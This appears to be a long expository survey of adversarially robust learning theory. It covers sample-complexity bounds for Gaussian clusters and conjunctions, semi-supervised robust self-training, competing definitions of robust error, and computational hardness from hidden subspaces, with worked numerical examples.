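The difference is whether altered values can be recognized. The average value of a coordinate differs between the classes by only 0.03, so tiny shifts in all coordinates can mislead a weighted sum. But a value of 0.99 can only be an altered 1, so rounding restores it. In the Gaussian model, every value is plausible under either label. Rounding also helps on images of handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, though Schmidt and colleagues saw no significant benefit on color photographs.

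### How this fits with the distribution-free theorem

Linear classifiers without an offset have VC dimension d, so learning them takes on the order of d/ε examples in the worst case, where ε is the permitted error. The theorems of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri give the same order for learning against an adversary. For d = 100 million and ε = 0.01, d/ε is 10 billion. On the Gaussian clusters, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning about 212, both far below the worst case. To contradict the theorems, a distribution would have to require many times 10 billion examples for robust learning.

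The clusters are easy to learn because their centers are 308 standard deviations apart. A classifier can point almost entirely in the wrong direction and still separate them. The adversary removes this room for error, so the learner has to find a much better direction. Ordinary learning has no such room for error on the distributions behind the worst-case lower bound.

The distinction between proper and improper learning does not explain the gap either, because RERM works for linear classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether a number of examples proportional to d would still be enough to learn a halfspace against an adversary. Cullina and colleagues showed in the same year that it is.

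The theorems still allow a distribution that can be learned from one example without an adversary but requires billions of examples with an adversary. Schmidt and colleagues asked whether gaps larger than √d exist when a good robust classifier exists.

### Clusters that overlap more

The factor √d depends on the clusters moving further apart, relative to the noise, as the dimension grows. Dan and colleagues removed this assumption. They measure difficulty by the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio S, which is the distance between the centers after the best attack, in standard deviations. This equals twice the length of μ − z in the same units. Without an adversary, z is zero and S is the usual distance between the centers.

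Two problems with the same ordinary difficulty can have very different values of S. Suppose each of 10,000 coordinates has noise of standard deviation 1, and the adversary can change each by up to 0.06. If μ is 0.06 in every coordinate, the adversary can merge the clusters, and no classifier does better than a coin toss. If μ is instead 6 in one coordinate and zero in the rest, its length is still 6, but the best robust error is about one in 700 million.

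Dan and colleagues' learner estimates μ and Σ from the data, computes the best attack against the estimated clusters, and uses the classifier from Bhagoji and colleagues' formula. Its robust error exceeds the lowest possible by about

e^(−S²/8) · d/n,

up to factors that matter less than the exponential when S is large. They proved a lower bound of the same form for every learner. The formula also covers ordinary learning, so it gives the extra cost of robustness directly. If the adversary reduces the distance between the centers from 6 to 4 standard deviations, reaching the same excess error takes about e^((36 − 16)/8), or 12, times as many examples.

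For fixed distances, this factor does not depend on d. Both kinds of learning need a number of examples proportional to d, as in the distribution-free theorem, and the adversary changes only the constant of proportionality. That constant can still be large in practice because it grows exponentially with the difference between the squared distances.

The square root of the dimension reappears in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026), which studies simplified versions of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network receives labeled examples, called demonstrations, in its input and classifies a new point without changing its weights. The adversary can move that point by a limited Euclidean distance. If this limit is smaller than the distance from zero to a cluster center by only a constant,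 reaching a fixed excess error takes one demonstration in ordinary classification and on the order of √d in robust classification.

In this result, the noise in each coordinate stays constant as d grows, and the number of examples needed grows with the square root of d because the adversary can move points almost far enough to merge the clusters. Suppose a center lies 10,000 from zero, the noise has standard deviation 1 in each of 100 million coordinates, and the adversary can move a point by 9,997. The ideal direction leaves a margin of 3 standard deviations. Averaging n examples loses about 5,000/n of that margin, so it takes about 5,000 examples to keep 2 standard deviations, for a robust error of 2.3 percent. If the adversary could move points by only 5,000, one example would leave a margin of about 2,000 standard deviations.

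### What more examples cannot fix, and when they hurt

Even unlimited data may leave a robust classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs than an ordinary one. Kumano proves this for adversarially trained transformers when the informative directions in the data have different amounts of noise. Take two coordinates with means 2 and 1 in the positive class, their negatives in the other class, and noise variances 4 and 0.25. Ordinary classification relies mostly on the second coordinate, which has little noise. An adversary that can move points by 0.89 threatens that coordinate more, because its mean is small, so the best robust classifier gives it less weight. These are the error rates when both classifiers are known exactly:

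| Classifier | Error on unaltered inputs | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary | 1.3% | 26.6% |
| Best robust | 3.7% | 18.6% |

More data can also make an adversarially trained classifier worse on unaltered inputs. Yifei Min, Lin Chen and Amin Karbasi described such cases in 2020. To see how it can happen, consider 100 coordinates with means of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, noise with standard deviation 2, and an adversary that can change each coordinate by r = 1.5. The learner chooses weights between −1 and 1 to maximize the average score yw·x on the training set after the worst attack. If aⱼ is the average of yxⱼ over the training examples, coordinate j contributes

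wⱼaⱼ − r|wⱼ|

to this average. The best weight is therefore 1 if aⱼ is above 1.5, −1 if aⱼ is below −1.5, and 0 otherwise.

With four examples, noise lifts about 31 of the 100 averages above 1.5 and pushes hardly any below −1.5. The learner keeps those coordinates, almost all with the correct sign, and misclassifies fewer than 1 percent of unaltered inputs. With 16 examples, the averages are more accurate, so only about 16 of them exceed 1.5, and the error is about 3 percent. With 100 examples, the learner usually keeps one coordinate or none, and the error is about 40 percent. With 400 examples, every weight is zero and the classifier does no better than chance. Without the adversary, the same learner would have an error below one in a million at 100 examples, so the gap in error between robust and ordinary training widens as the number of examples grows.

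The decline occurs because r is larger than the mean of every coordinate. The adversary can therefore merge the two clusters, so no classifier has a robust error below 50 percent, but the learner can't detect this from a small sample. If r were below 1, all the weights would eventually settle at 1, and more examples would help.

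## Replacing labeled examples with unlabeled ones

To be robust at an input x, a classifier must label x correctly and keep the same label throughout U(x). Its robust error is therefore at most

ordinary error + probability that its prediction changes somewhere in U(x).

The second term does not involve the true labels, so a learner can estimate it from unlabeled inputs, which are usually much cheaper than labeled ones. It is also often the larger term. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) cites an adversarially trained network that misclassified 13 percent of color photographs when they were unaltered and 54 percent when they were attacked, so the attack must have changed its prediction on at least 41 percent of the photographs.

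### Self-training on two clusters

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, returned to the two Gaussian clusters and asked how many of the extra examples need labels. They used self-training, an old method in which the learner trains a classifier on the few labeled examples and uses it to label the rest. The learner then trains a second classifier on the newly labeled inputs as if their labels were correct. On the clusters, the learner trains each classifier by averaging the vectors yx.

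In the earlier example, there are d = 100 million coordinates, the noise has standard deviation 65, and the adversary can change each coordinate by 0.5. The first classifier, trained on one labeled example, mislabels 0.9 percent of inputs. In the second average, each correctly labeled input adds the cluster center θ, and each mislabeled one subtracts it. The average therefore contains θ multiplied by 1 − 2 · 0.009, or 0.982. Making up for this loss takes 1/0.982² = 1.04 times as many inputs. About 907 unlabeled examples and one labeled example therefore give the same robust error as 875 labeled examples, 1 percent.

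This calculation assumes that the noise still averages out even though the assigned labels depend on the noisy inputs. Carmon and colleagues proved that it does. An assigned label depends only on the input's component along the first classifier's weight vector. In directions perpendicular to that vector, the noise is independent of the label and averages out as usual.

A much less accurate first classifier would also work. If it mislabels a third of the inputs, the average shrinks to a third of θ, and the learner needs nine times as many inputs as it would with correct labels. The method fails only if the first classifier is wrong half the time.

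In the general theorem, n₀ is a number of labeled examples that brings the ordinary error down to at most 1/3. With those n₀ labels and

288 r²√(n₀d)

unlabeled examples, self-training has an expected robust error of at most 0.1 percent, provided d/n₀ is large enough. If all the examples have labels, 4r²√(n₀d) are enough. The ratio of 72 between the two comes mostly from caution in the proof, which guarantees only that a sixth of θ survives. Uesato and colleagues independently proved a similar result for a single labeled example and on the order of r²√d unlabeled ones. At least one label is necessary, because exchanging θ and −θ does not change the distribution of the inputs.

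Unlabeled data are often less relevant than the labeled examples. Carmon and colleagues modeled this by drawing only a fraction α of the unlabeled inputs from the clusters and making the rest noise. The noise inputs contribute nothing to the part of the average that points along θ, so that part is multiplied by α and the learner needs 1/α² times as many inputs. If half the inputs are irrelevant, the learner needs about 3,600 instead of 907, and about 1,800 of them are relevant. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training cannot avoid the 1/α² factor. If all the inputs were noise, the second classifier would approach the first.

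### Experiments on images

For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues used ordinary training in the first step and adversarial training in the second. The first network only has to assign good labels to unaltered images, so it does not need to be robust.

Carmon and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes with 50,000 labeled training images. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled part of 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection in which most images fall outside those ten classes. They trained a classifier to recognize the ten classes and an eleventh, "none of these", and used it to pick 500,000 more images from the collection, leaving out any that were close to a test image. The network that labeled these images was right on 96 percent of the CIFAR-10 test set.

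The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The final network classified 62.5 percent of attacked test images correctly, compared with 55.4 percent for the best earlier method trained on the labeled images alone. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 84.9 to 89.7 percent. When both steps used ordinary training on the same 500,000 images, accuracy was 96.4 percent on unaltered images and zero under attack. The extra images therefore improve accuracy under attack only when combined with robust training.

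Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may exist. Carmon and colleagues therefore also trained networks whose robustness they could certify with a method based on random noise. At a smaller radius of 2/255, adding unlabeled data raised certified accuracy from 58.6 to 63.8 percent.

With 100,000 unlabeled images, the gain was about half as large as with 500,000. The gain was still noticeable when half of the added images were drawn at random from the large collection. Adding standard distortions of the labeled images, such as masking out patches, gave essentially no gain. With labels for only 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the method still beat robust training on all 50,000 labeled images. This comparison somewhat understates the role of labels, because the classifier that picked the extra images was trained on labeled ones.

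A cleaner test is to remove labels from a dataset that already has them. Carmon and colleagues did this with SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers with 73,000 core training images and 531,000 extra ones. Uesato and colleagues did it with SVHN, keeping 1,000 labels, and with CIFAR-10, keeping 4,000. The table gives the percentage of attacked test images that each network classified correctly.

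| Experiment | Labeled images only | With unlabeled images added | With the same images, all labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN, 73,000 + 531,000 | 75.3 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN, 1,000 + 60,000 | 66.0 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 4,000 + 32,000 | 32.5 | 54.1 | 55.5 |

In all three cases, the images without their labels brought more than 90 percent of the gain. The extra SVHN images are easier than the core ones, which probably helped the first network label them correctly. But Uesato and colleagues also found that the labels need not be very accurate. On CIFAR-10 they varied the first network's error rate from 7 to 48 percent. Robust accuracy hardly changed for error rates up to 23 percent, and even at 48 percent it was 6.3 points above the best result without unlabeled data. Ordinary accuracy, though, fell by nearly 0.8 points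 for each additional point of error in the assigned labels. They explain the gain in robust accuracy by the second term of the bound above, because an image with the wrong label still teaches the network not to change its prediction nearby.

Their experiments with 80 Million Tiny Images were less favorable. Adding 200,000 images raised robust accuracy from 57.1 to 62.2 percent against a common attack, but only from 52.6 to 53.4 percent against the strongest attack they had. A much deeper network reached 56.3 percent. Adding 500,000 images instead of 200,000 lowered the result to 49.0 percent, which they attribute to a larger share of unsuitable images. Carmon and colleagues had gained seven points from a set of the same size and origin, perhaps because they selected the images differently. However, they measured that gain with weaker attacks, so the true gain may be smaller.

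### Which dimension sets the number of labels

Carmon and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether enough unlabeled data would always close the gap between ordinary and robust learning. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) answered this question for the distribution-free model. From here on, d is again the VC dimension.

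The result uses a smaller dimension, v, which is the largest number of inputs whose whole perturbation sets H can label in every possible way. This means that for every pattern of labels, some classifier in H gives the first label to all of U(x₁), the second to all of U(x₂), and so on. If U(x) contains only x, v equals d. Otherwise it can be much smaller. For halfspaces on inputs of length at most 1, with an adversary that can move them a distance of 0.1, v is about 100 however many coordinates there are, while d is 785 for images with 784 pixels.

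A second dimension, s, sets a lower limit on the total number of examples. It counts pairs of inputs, one positive and one negative, that the adversary can change into the same point. s is the largest number of such pairs for which, whichever input is chosen from each pair, some classifier in H robustly classifies all the chosen inputs correctly. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro introduced both dimensions in 2019 and showed that v ≤ s ≤ d and that every robust learner needs on the order of s/ε examples.

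A variant of the earlier example with triples separates the two. Let the inputs be 10, 11 and 12, then 20, 21 and 22, and so on for 1,000 triples. The adversary can shift an input by at most 1, so it can now move either end point to the middle. As before, the classifiers in H differ only on the middle numbers, which they label in every possible way. They all label the lowest number in each triple 1 and the highest 0.

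No classifier in H labels all of U(10) with 0, since 10 always gets label 1, and none labels all of U(12) with 1, since 12 always gets label 0. U(11) contains both 10 and 12, so no classifier gives it a single label. The other triples work the same way, so v is 0. But a classifier in H can robustly classify either 10 or 12 by giving 11 the same label as that point. This choice is independent in each triple, so s and d are both 1,000.

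Suppose the data contain one end point of each triple, chosen in advance by a coin toss, and all triples are equally likely. Without an adversary, the learner needs no examples, because every classifier in H labels the end points correctly. With an adversary, the learner must know which end point occurs in each triple so that it can give the middle number the same label. An unlabeled example shows this as well as a labeled one does. The learner has to guess on triples it has not seen, so its expected robust error after n examples is ½ · 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 1 percent after about 3,900 unlabeled examples.

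### The general algorithm

The learner of Attias and colleagues resembles robust self-training. It first makes each classifier in H undefined at any x where the classifier does not give all of U(x) the same label, and it counts undefined predictions as errors. In the robustly realizable setting, some classifier in H is constant on the perturbation set of every input that occurs, so it is still perfect after this change. The modified class has VC dimension v. The learner uses the labeled examples to find a classifier h₁ with ordinary error at most ε/3, then labels the unlabeled inputs with h₁ and runs an agnostic robust learner on them.

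The total error is at most ε. The perfect classifier disagrees with the assigned labels on at most ε/3 of the inputs, the robust learner does at most ε/3 worse than that, and the assigned labels differ from the true ones on at most another ε/3. Mistakes in the assigned labels had to average out for the Gaussian clusters, but they don't have to here because h₁ is accurate enough.

The number of labels needed is of order

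(v + log(1/δ))/ε.

The bound from Attias and colleagues had an extra squared logarithm in its first term, because ERM can fail on classes with undefined predictions and the known alternatives were not optimal. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) removed the squared logarithm. No learner can succeed with fewer labels, even if it knows exactly which inputs occur.

Unlabeled data do not make proper learning possible in general. In the class with private points, all the labels were 1, so an unlabeled sample was as informative as a labeled one, and no finite sample was enough for a proper learner. But if the learner knows exactly which inputs can occur, it can learn properly by discarding every classifier that is not constant on each of those inputs' perturbation sets and running ERM on the rest.

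### Why ordinary learning offers no such saving

*Relatively Smart* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that unlabeled data do not improve the worst-case rates of ordinary PAC learning, though they can help greatly with particular input distributions. The labels in the lower-bound construction are random, so even perfect knowledge of the input distribution gives a learner no information about them. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019) reports that, even for a favorable input distribution, knowing the distribution reduces the number of labels by a factor of at most order ln|H| for finite classes and order d log(1/ε) for classes of VC dimension d.

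Robust learning differs because part of what the learner lacks is information about the inputs. In the triples, that was all it lacked.

### What the 2026 bounds change

The last step of the algorithm can use any agnostic robust learner, and that learner determines how many unlabeled examples are needed. The best one in 2022 needed on the order of d·d*/ε unlabeled examples, ignoring logarithms, where d* is the dual VC dimension. The bagging bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri lowers this to (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Hanneke and Shaeiri do not discuss unlabeled data, but the result follows from substituting their bound, since the lowest robust error on the assigned labels is at most ε/3. Montasser's agnostic bound would not be enough, because it grows with 1/ε² even when the lowest robust error is small.

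The same progress reduces the advantage of unlabeled data. Attias and colleagues had pointed out that even a simpler version of their method, with an ordinary learner in the first step, cut the number of labels from exponential in d to linear. A fully supervised learner now achieves linear dependence too. The remaining advantage comes from the difference between v and s, which can be arbitrarily large. The total number of examples must still be at least on the order of s/ε.

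### When no classifier is robustly perfect

In the agnostic setting, the algorithm guarantees only that the robust error is at most 3R* + ε, where R* is the lowest robust error in H. The first classifier may mislabel a share R* of the inputs, so the best classifier in H can appear to err on 2R* of them. Measuring error against the true labels again can add another R*. If R* is 10 percent, the guarantee is just above 30 percent. In November, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) removed another squared logarithm from the number of labels, which is now of order (v + log(1/δ))/ε².

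Attias and colleagues state that reaching R* + ε takes on the order of s/ε² labels, even if the learner knows the input distribution. Their proof is a sketch and seems to have a gap. In the hard cases it uses, the hidden answer determines how often each input occurs, so a learner that knew the input distribution could infer the answer from it alone.

Attias and colleagues also state that, for some classes, a learner with only on the order of v labels cannot get an error below 3/2 · R*. In the triples, suppose both end points occur equally often and share a label, chosen by a coin toss for each triple. The best classifier in H is right at one end point of each triple, so R* is 1/2. If a learner has no label for a triple and picks one of the two options in H at random, its expected error there is 3/4, which is 3/2 · R*. But an improper learner could give the whole triple a single random label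 and be wrong only half the time, so the argument covers only proper learners. Attias and colleagues leave open the best error a learner can guarantee with so few labels.

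## Monotone conjunctions: when the true label can change with the input

So far, a robust classifier has had to give every altered input the label of the original. Under this definition, even a perfect classifier can have a robust error above zero. In the blood test with readings spread evenly from 0 to 100 and shifts of up to 10, the true cut-off of 40 had a robust error of 20 percent.

The second definition, exact-in-the-ball robustness, uses the true label of the altered input instead. Let c be the true rule, which labels every possible input, including those that never occur in the data. The exact-in-the-ball robust error of a classifier h is

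the probability, over x from D, that h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x).

The earlier definition has c(x) in place of c(z), and researchers often call it constant-in-the-ball. The ball is U(x), usually all inputs within some distance of x.

The two definitions can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity rules, which answer 1 if the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. With uniformly random bits, the robust errors are:

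| Classifier | Constant-in-the-ball | Exact-in-the-ball |
|---|---|---|
| The true parity rule | 100% | 0% |
| Always 0 | 50% | 100% |

The true rule always has an exact-in-the-ball error of zero, but a nearly correct classifier can have a large one. Suppose the learner in the blood test puts its cut-off at 41 instead of 40. Its ordinary error is 1 percent, but the adversary can move any reading between 30 and 51 into the gap between the cut-offs, so the robust error is 21 percent. With a cut-off of 40.001, the robust error is still 20 percent. If readings are real numbers, the learner cannot find the exact cut-off from any finite sample, so more data never brings the robust error below 20 percent. If the test reports readings in thousandths, the learner can find the exact cut-off, but this takes about 300,000 examples instead of 60. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos,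 Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) makes the same observation about halfspaces, which are impossible to learn in this sense with real numbers and may take exponentially many examples with finite precision.

### No guarantee for every distribution

In the rest of this section, inputs are mostly strings of n bits, m is the number of examples, and the adversary can flip up to ρ bits. In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that practically no class has a distribution-free guarantee under the exact-in-the-ball definition, even when ρ = 1.

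Suppose H contains two classifiers that agree on one input and disagree on another. If we change the first input into the second one bit at a time, at some step we move from an input z where they agree to a neighbor z′ where they disagree. Suppose also that the data consist only of z. The training labels are then the same whichever classifier is the true rule, so no amount of data can show which one it is. But the adversary can change z to z′, where any prediction is wrong under one of the two classifiers. If both are equally likely to be the true rule, the expected robust error is at least 1/2. This argument applies to every class except those that contain a single classifier or only two classifiers that disagree on every input.

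In the doctoral thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) concedes that such distributions are unnatural. For example, if the data contain the same feature twice, an altered input in which the two copies differ may be meaningless, and it seems unfair to demand a correct answer there. Results for well-behaved distributions, such as uniformly random bits, are therefore more telling.

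### Two rules that look the same

A monotone conjunction is an AND of unnegated variables, so it labels an input 1 only if all of those variables are 1. The ordinary learner starts with all n variables and removes any that is 0 in a positive example. There are 2ⁿ monotone conjunctions, so by the finite-class bound, (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. For n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 70,000.

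Now let the adversary flip up to 20 bits, or 2 percent of the input. Let c₁ be the AND of the first 40 bits and c₂ the AND of the next 40. A random input satisfies each with probability 2^(−40), about one in 1.1 trillion. A sample of 380 billion examples has an even chance of containing no input that satisfies either. If it contains none, all its labels are 0, and the learner cannot tell which rule produced them.

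Without an adversary this would hardly matter, because a classifier that always answers 0 is almost never wrong. But with probability 56 percent, at least 20 of the 40 bits in c₂ are already 1 in a random input, and the adversary can flip the rest to satisfy c₂. These flips don't change the bits in c₁, so c₁ almost certainly stays false. The two rules then disagree, and any answer is wrong for one of them. The learner's robust errors under the two rules therefore add up to at least 56 percent, so they average at least 28 percent. Since the sample is uninformative at least half the time, the expected robust error is at least 14 percent.

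In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) turned this argument into a general lower bound. For any constant κ < 2, every learner needs at least 2^(κρ) examples when ρ is large enough but no more than n/4. The bound also applies to every class that contains monotone conjunctions, including halfspaces, and holds for improper learners and those with unlimited computing power.

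### The threshold at log n flips

The lower bound grows roughly as 4^ρ. At ρ = log₂ n this is n², which is still polynomial in n. If ρ grows faster than log n, the bound outgrows every polynomial.

When ρ is at most a constant times log n, the ordinary learner is robust with polynomially many examples. In the proof by Gourdeau and colleagues, short conjunctions are true often enough for the learner to identify them exactly, so there are no errors to exploit. The learner may get a long conjunction wrong, but it never removes a bit that belongs in it, so its classifier can be wrong only at inputs that satisfy the true conjunction. To reach such an input, the adversary must flip every bit in the conjunction that is 0. In a typical input about half of those bits are 0, which is more than the adversary can flip if the conjunction is long.

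The polynomial can be very large. For n = 1,000, ρ = 10, ε = δ = 0.01 and uniformly random bits, the adversary can rarely change the value of a conjunction of 35 or more bits. By this argument, identifying a conjunction of 34 bits takes about 400 billion examples, while the lower bound at ρ = 10 is only about 360,000.

The positive result also holds when the bits are not exactly uniform, as long as flipping one bit changes the probability of an input by at most a constant factor α. Such distributions are called log-Lipschitz. Their features can be somewhat dependent, as height and weight are, but no feature can duplicate another.

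In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues extended the result to decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules. If each condition involves at most j bits, the number of examples needed is polynomial, but the exponent of 1/ε in their bound is of order 8^j(1 + α)^(2j²). For uniform bits (α = 1) and j = 2, this expression equals 16,384.

Parity rules, which gave odd results under the constant-in-the-ball definition, can be learned robustly against any number of flips. Two different parities disagree on half of all uniformly random inputs, so a learner that outputs a parity with error below 50 percent has found the true rule. Gourdeau leaves open whether every learner with polynomial sample complexity also withstands log n flips when the input bits are uniformly random. The question is unresolved even for halfspaces.

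### Concentration of measure

Diochnos and colleagues used a different argument that covers many more classes and input spaces. Suppose inputs have n = 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates, so a typical input has length 100. The true rule is a halfspace through the origin. For any number of examples m, there are two such halfspaces that disagree on only a fraction 1/(100m) of inputs. The sample has a 99 percent chance of missing all of these inputs. If it does, the learner errs on at least half of those inputs for at least one of the two halfspaces, so its ordinary error is at least 1/(200m).

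With 600 billion examples, that is one input in 120 trillion. But in a high-dimensional space, even an error region this small is close to almost every input. An input's distance to the region depends on many independent coordinates that each have little influence, so it varies little from one input to the next. Because the distance is zero inside the region, it cannot be large for most other inputs unless the region is extraordinarily improbable. This effect is called concentration of measure. In the example, an adversary that can move inputs by a distance of 10, a tenth of their typical length, can push 99 percent of them into the error region.

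With 40,000 coordinates, a tenth of the typical length is 20, and the same calculation gives 10⁶⁷ examples instead of 600 billion. In general, if the adversary can change inputs by a fraction f of their typical length, the learner needs at least 2^(Cf²n) examples, for some constant C, to achieve a robust error of at most 90 percent with probability 51 percent. Withstanding every change that is a vanishing fraction of the typical length therefore takes a number of examples exponential in n. Diochnos and colleagues also show that at least half of all halfspaces through the origin are this hard to learn.

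The same theorem applies to bits, but the exponent is then of order ρ²/n, so the bound is useful only if ρ is well above √n. For 20 flips out of 1,000 bits, ρ²/n is 0.4 and the bound is nearly trivial, while the argument with two conjunctions gives a bound in the hundreds of billions.

### Asking about nearby points

The learner in these problems doesn't know the true labels of altered inputs. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that can ask about points near the training inputs.

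With a local membership query, the learner picks a point near a training example and receives its true label. This barely helps when the conjunction may include negated bits. A fixed set of 2ρ bits has 2^(2ρ) conjunctions that use every bit, either plain or negated, and any input satisfies exactly one of them. A label of 0 therefore rules out only that one. For ρ = 20 there are 1.1 trillion candidates, so even 100 billion labels would probably all be 0. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries together are not enough, even if the learner can query points at any distance from the training inputs. If no bit is negated, n unrestricted queries are enough to identify the conjunction. Each query asks for the label of the all-ones input with a single bit set to 0. But the all-ones input is usually about n/2 flips away from the nearest training example, so local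 queries cannot reach it.

A local equivalence query is much more powerful. The learner submits a classifier and a training input, and an oracle either confirms that the classifier is correct everywhere within a certain distance of the input or returns a point in that region where it is wrong. If this distance equals the adversary's budget ρ, conjunctions are robustly learnable under every distribution. The learner starts with the AND of all bits and their negations, and each counterexample removes at least one term. For n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, about 110,000 examples and 112,000 queries are enough. The number of examples is the finite-class bound for ordinary learning, so robust learning adds only the queries.

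The guarantee fails if the oracle checks even one flip fewer than the adversary can make. Suppose the adversary can flip ρ bits, the oracle checks only up to ρ − 1 flips, and the data consist only of the all-zeros input. The AND of the first ρ bits and the AND of the first ρ + 1 bits are both false everywhere the oracle checks, so the oracle cannot distinguish them, but ρ flips can make the first true while the second stays false.

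Gourdeau and colleagues suggest approximating the oracle with an attack that searches for points where the classifier is wrong, a form of adversarial training. Someone still has to supply the true labels of those points, which may be hard because Baum and Lang found in 1992 that human labelers often could not make sense of handwritten characters generated by a learning algorithm.

### Why the 2026 upper bounds still hold

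Montasser and Hanneke and Shaeiri proved their bounds for the constant-in-the-ball definition, which gives very different results on the same problems. For the 40-bit conjunction with 20 flips, a classifier that always answers 0 needs no data and has a constant-in-the-ball error of one in 1.1 trillion. The adversary can still satisfy the conjunction on more than half of all inputs, but the answer 0 now counts as correct there.

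In the halfspace example, 99 percent of inputs lie within a distance of 2.6 of the true boundary, so an adversary that can move an input by 10 can change almost every true label. Every classifier then has a constant-in-the-ball error of at least about 50 percent. The agnostic guarantee only requires the learner to come close to the best classifier in H.

### Which definition fits practice

Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact-in-the-ball definition because an adversary should succeed only when the classifier's label for the altered input differs from the true one. Under the other definition, the true rule can have a large error, and as the adversary's budget grows, the best classifier eventually gives every input the same label. The exact-in-the-ball definition is harder to use in practice because measuring the error requires true labels for altered inputs, which a training set does not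 contain.

Diochnos and colleagues, who also use the exact-in-the-ball definition, acknowledge that the choice of definition makes no difference for images or speech if small changes preserve the label a person would give. In that case c(z) = c(x) throughout U(x), and every classifier has the same robust error under both definitions. The 2026 upper bounds then also apply to exact-in-the-ball learning, provided the true rule belongs to H. Diochnos and colleagues assert that small changes usually preserve the label, but they do not measure this.

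If small changes to photographs leave their true labels the same, the exponential lower bound proved by Diochnos and colleagues does not apply to photographs. In a concentrated space with two classes of similar size, small changes can alter the true label of nearly every input, for the same reason that they can move nearly every input into a small error region. Photographs whose labels stay the same under such changes therefore cannot be concentrated in this way. Diochnos and colleagues leave the sample complexity for real images open.

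Whether a small change can alter the true label may also depend on the dataset. Gourdeau considers the classes in CIFAR-10 well separated, since a small change does not turn a boat into a dog. Handwritten digits are less well separated, because a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, and some digits could be either a 1 or a 7 even before any change. For such cases, Suggala and colleagues proposed in 2019 counting a change as adversarial only if it alters the classifier's prediction while the true label stays the same. The true rule then has no adversarial errors, but neither does a classifier that always makes the same prediction, so this measure is useful only alongside ordinary error.

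## Tasks where the data suffice but the computation does not

Sample complexity does not include the time a learner needs to process its examples. If no fast algorithm exists for the search RERM requires, a learner can have enough data and still fail to find a robust classifier. Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

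Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable to adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers had not yet found the right algorithm. They cited the logarithmic bound for finite classes as evidence against a shortage of data. They constructed a task to show that computation can be the obstacle.

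### A hidden subspace

The construction starts from two distributions on the real line that are hard to tell apart by their averages. A value from class 0 is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A value from class 1 is 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, like the standard normal distribution. They first differ in the average fourth power, which is 1 for class 0 and 3 for class 1. Yet every value of one class is at least 0.73 away from every value of the other.

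Now take inputs with 10,000 coordinates and choose 100 perpendicular directions at random. Along each of these directions, an input follows the distribution of its class, and along all the others it is normal noise. Two inputs from different classes are at least 0.73 · √100 = 7.3 apart, so a classifier that uses the right 100 directions withstands any shift of length up to 3.6. To a learner that doesn't know those directions, the two classes look like clouds with the same center and spread in every direction.

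In this small version, a learner could find the hidden directions by looking for unusual fourth moments, which are averages of fourth powers. Bubeck and colleagues therefore make the distributions match the normal one in many more moments. This brings the values of the two classes closer together, so they add hidden directions to compensate. The logarithm of the number of possible subspaces is at most proportional to the number of coordinates, so RERM needs only about as many examples as there are coordinates.

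### Statistical queries

It is hard to prove that no efficient algorithm solves a task, so Bubeck and colleagues instead restrict the learner to statistical queries. In each query, the learner submits a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data distribution with an error of up to τ. About 1/τ² examples are enough to answer one query, or 10,000 for τ = 0.01. Most learning algorithms fit this model, including gradient descent, whose steps depend on the data only through averages. Nearest-neighbor methods do not, because they use individual examples.

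The task is hard because a query about the wrong directions reveals almost nothing. If there is a single hidden direction and the learner queries another that has cosine c with it, most of what the learner sees is noise, and the difference in fourth powers is multiplied by c⁴. With 10,000 coordinates, c is typically about 0.01 for a random direction, so a difference of 2 becomes 0.00000002. If class 0 matches the normal distribution in its first 19 moments, the first difference is in the 20th, and it shrinks to less than 10⁻³³.

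A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many subspaces that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and one query can test only a tiny fraction of them. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the learner needs exponentially many queries, even for some exponentially small values of τ, for which no polynomial number of examples could supply the answers.

In the construction so far, even ordinary learning is computationally hard. Bubeck and colleagues make it easy by adding one coordinate, which is 0 for class 0 and a small positive number for class 1, so a linear classifier can predict the label from that coordinate alone. An adversary that can move inputs by slightly more than this number can overwrite the coordinate, so a robust learner has to rely on the hidden subspace.

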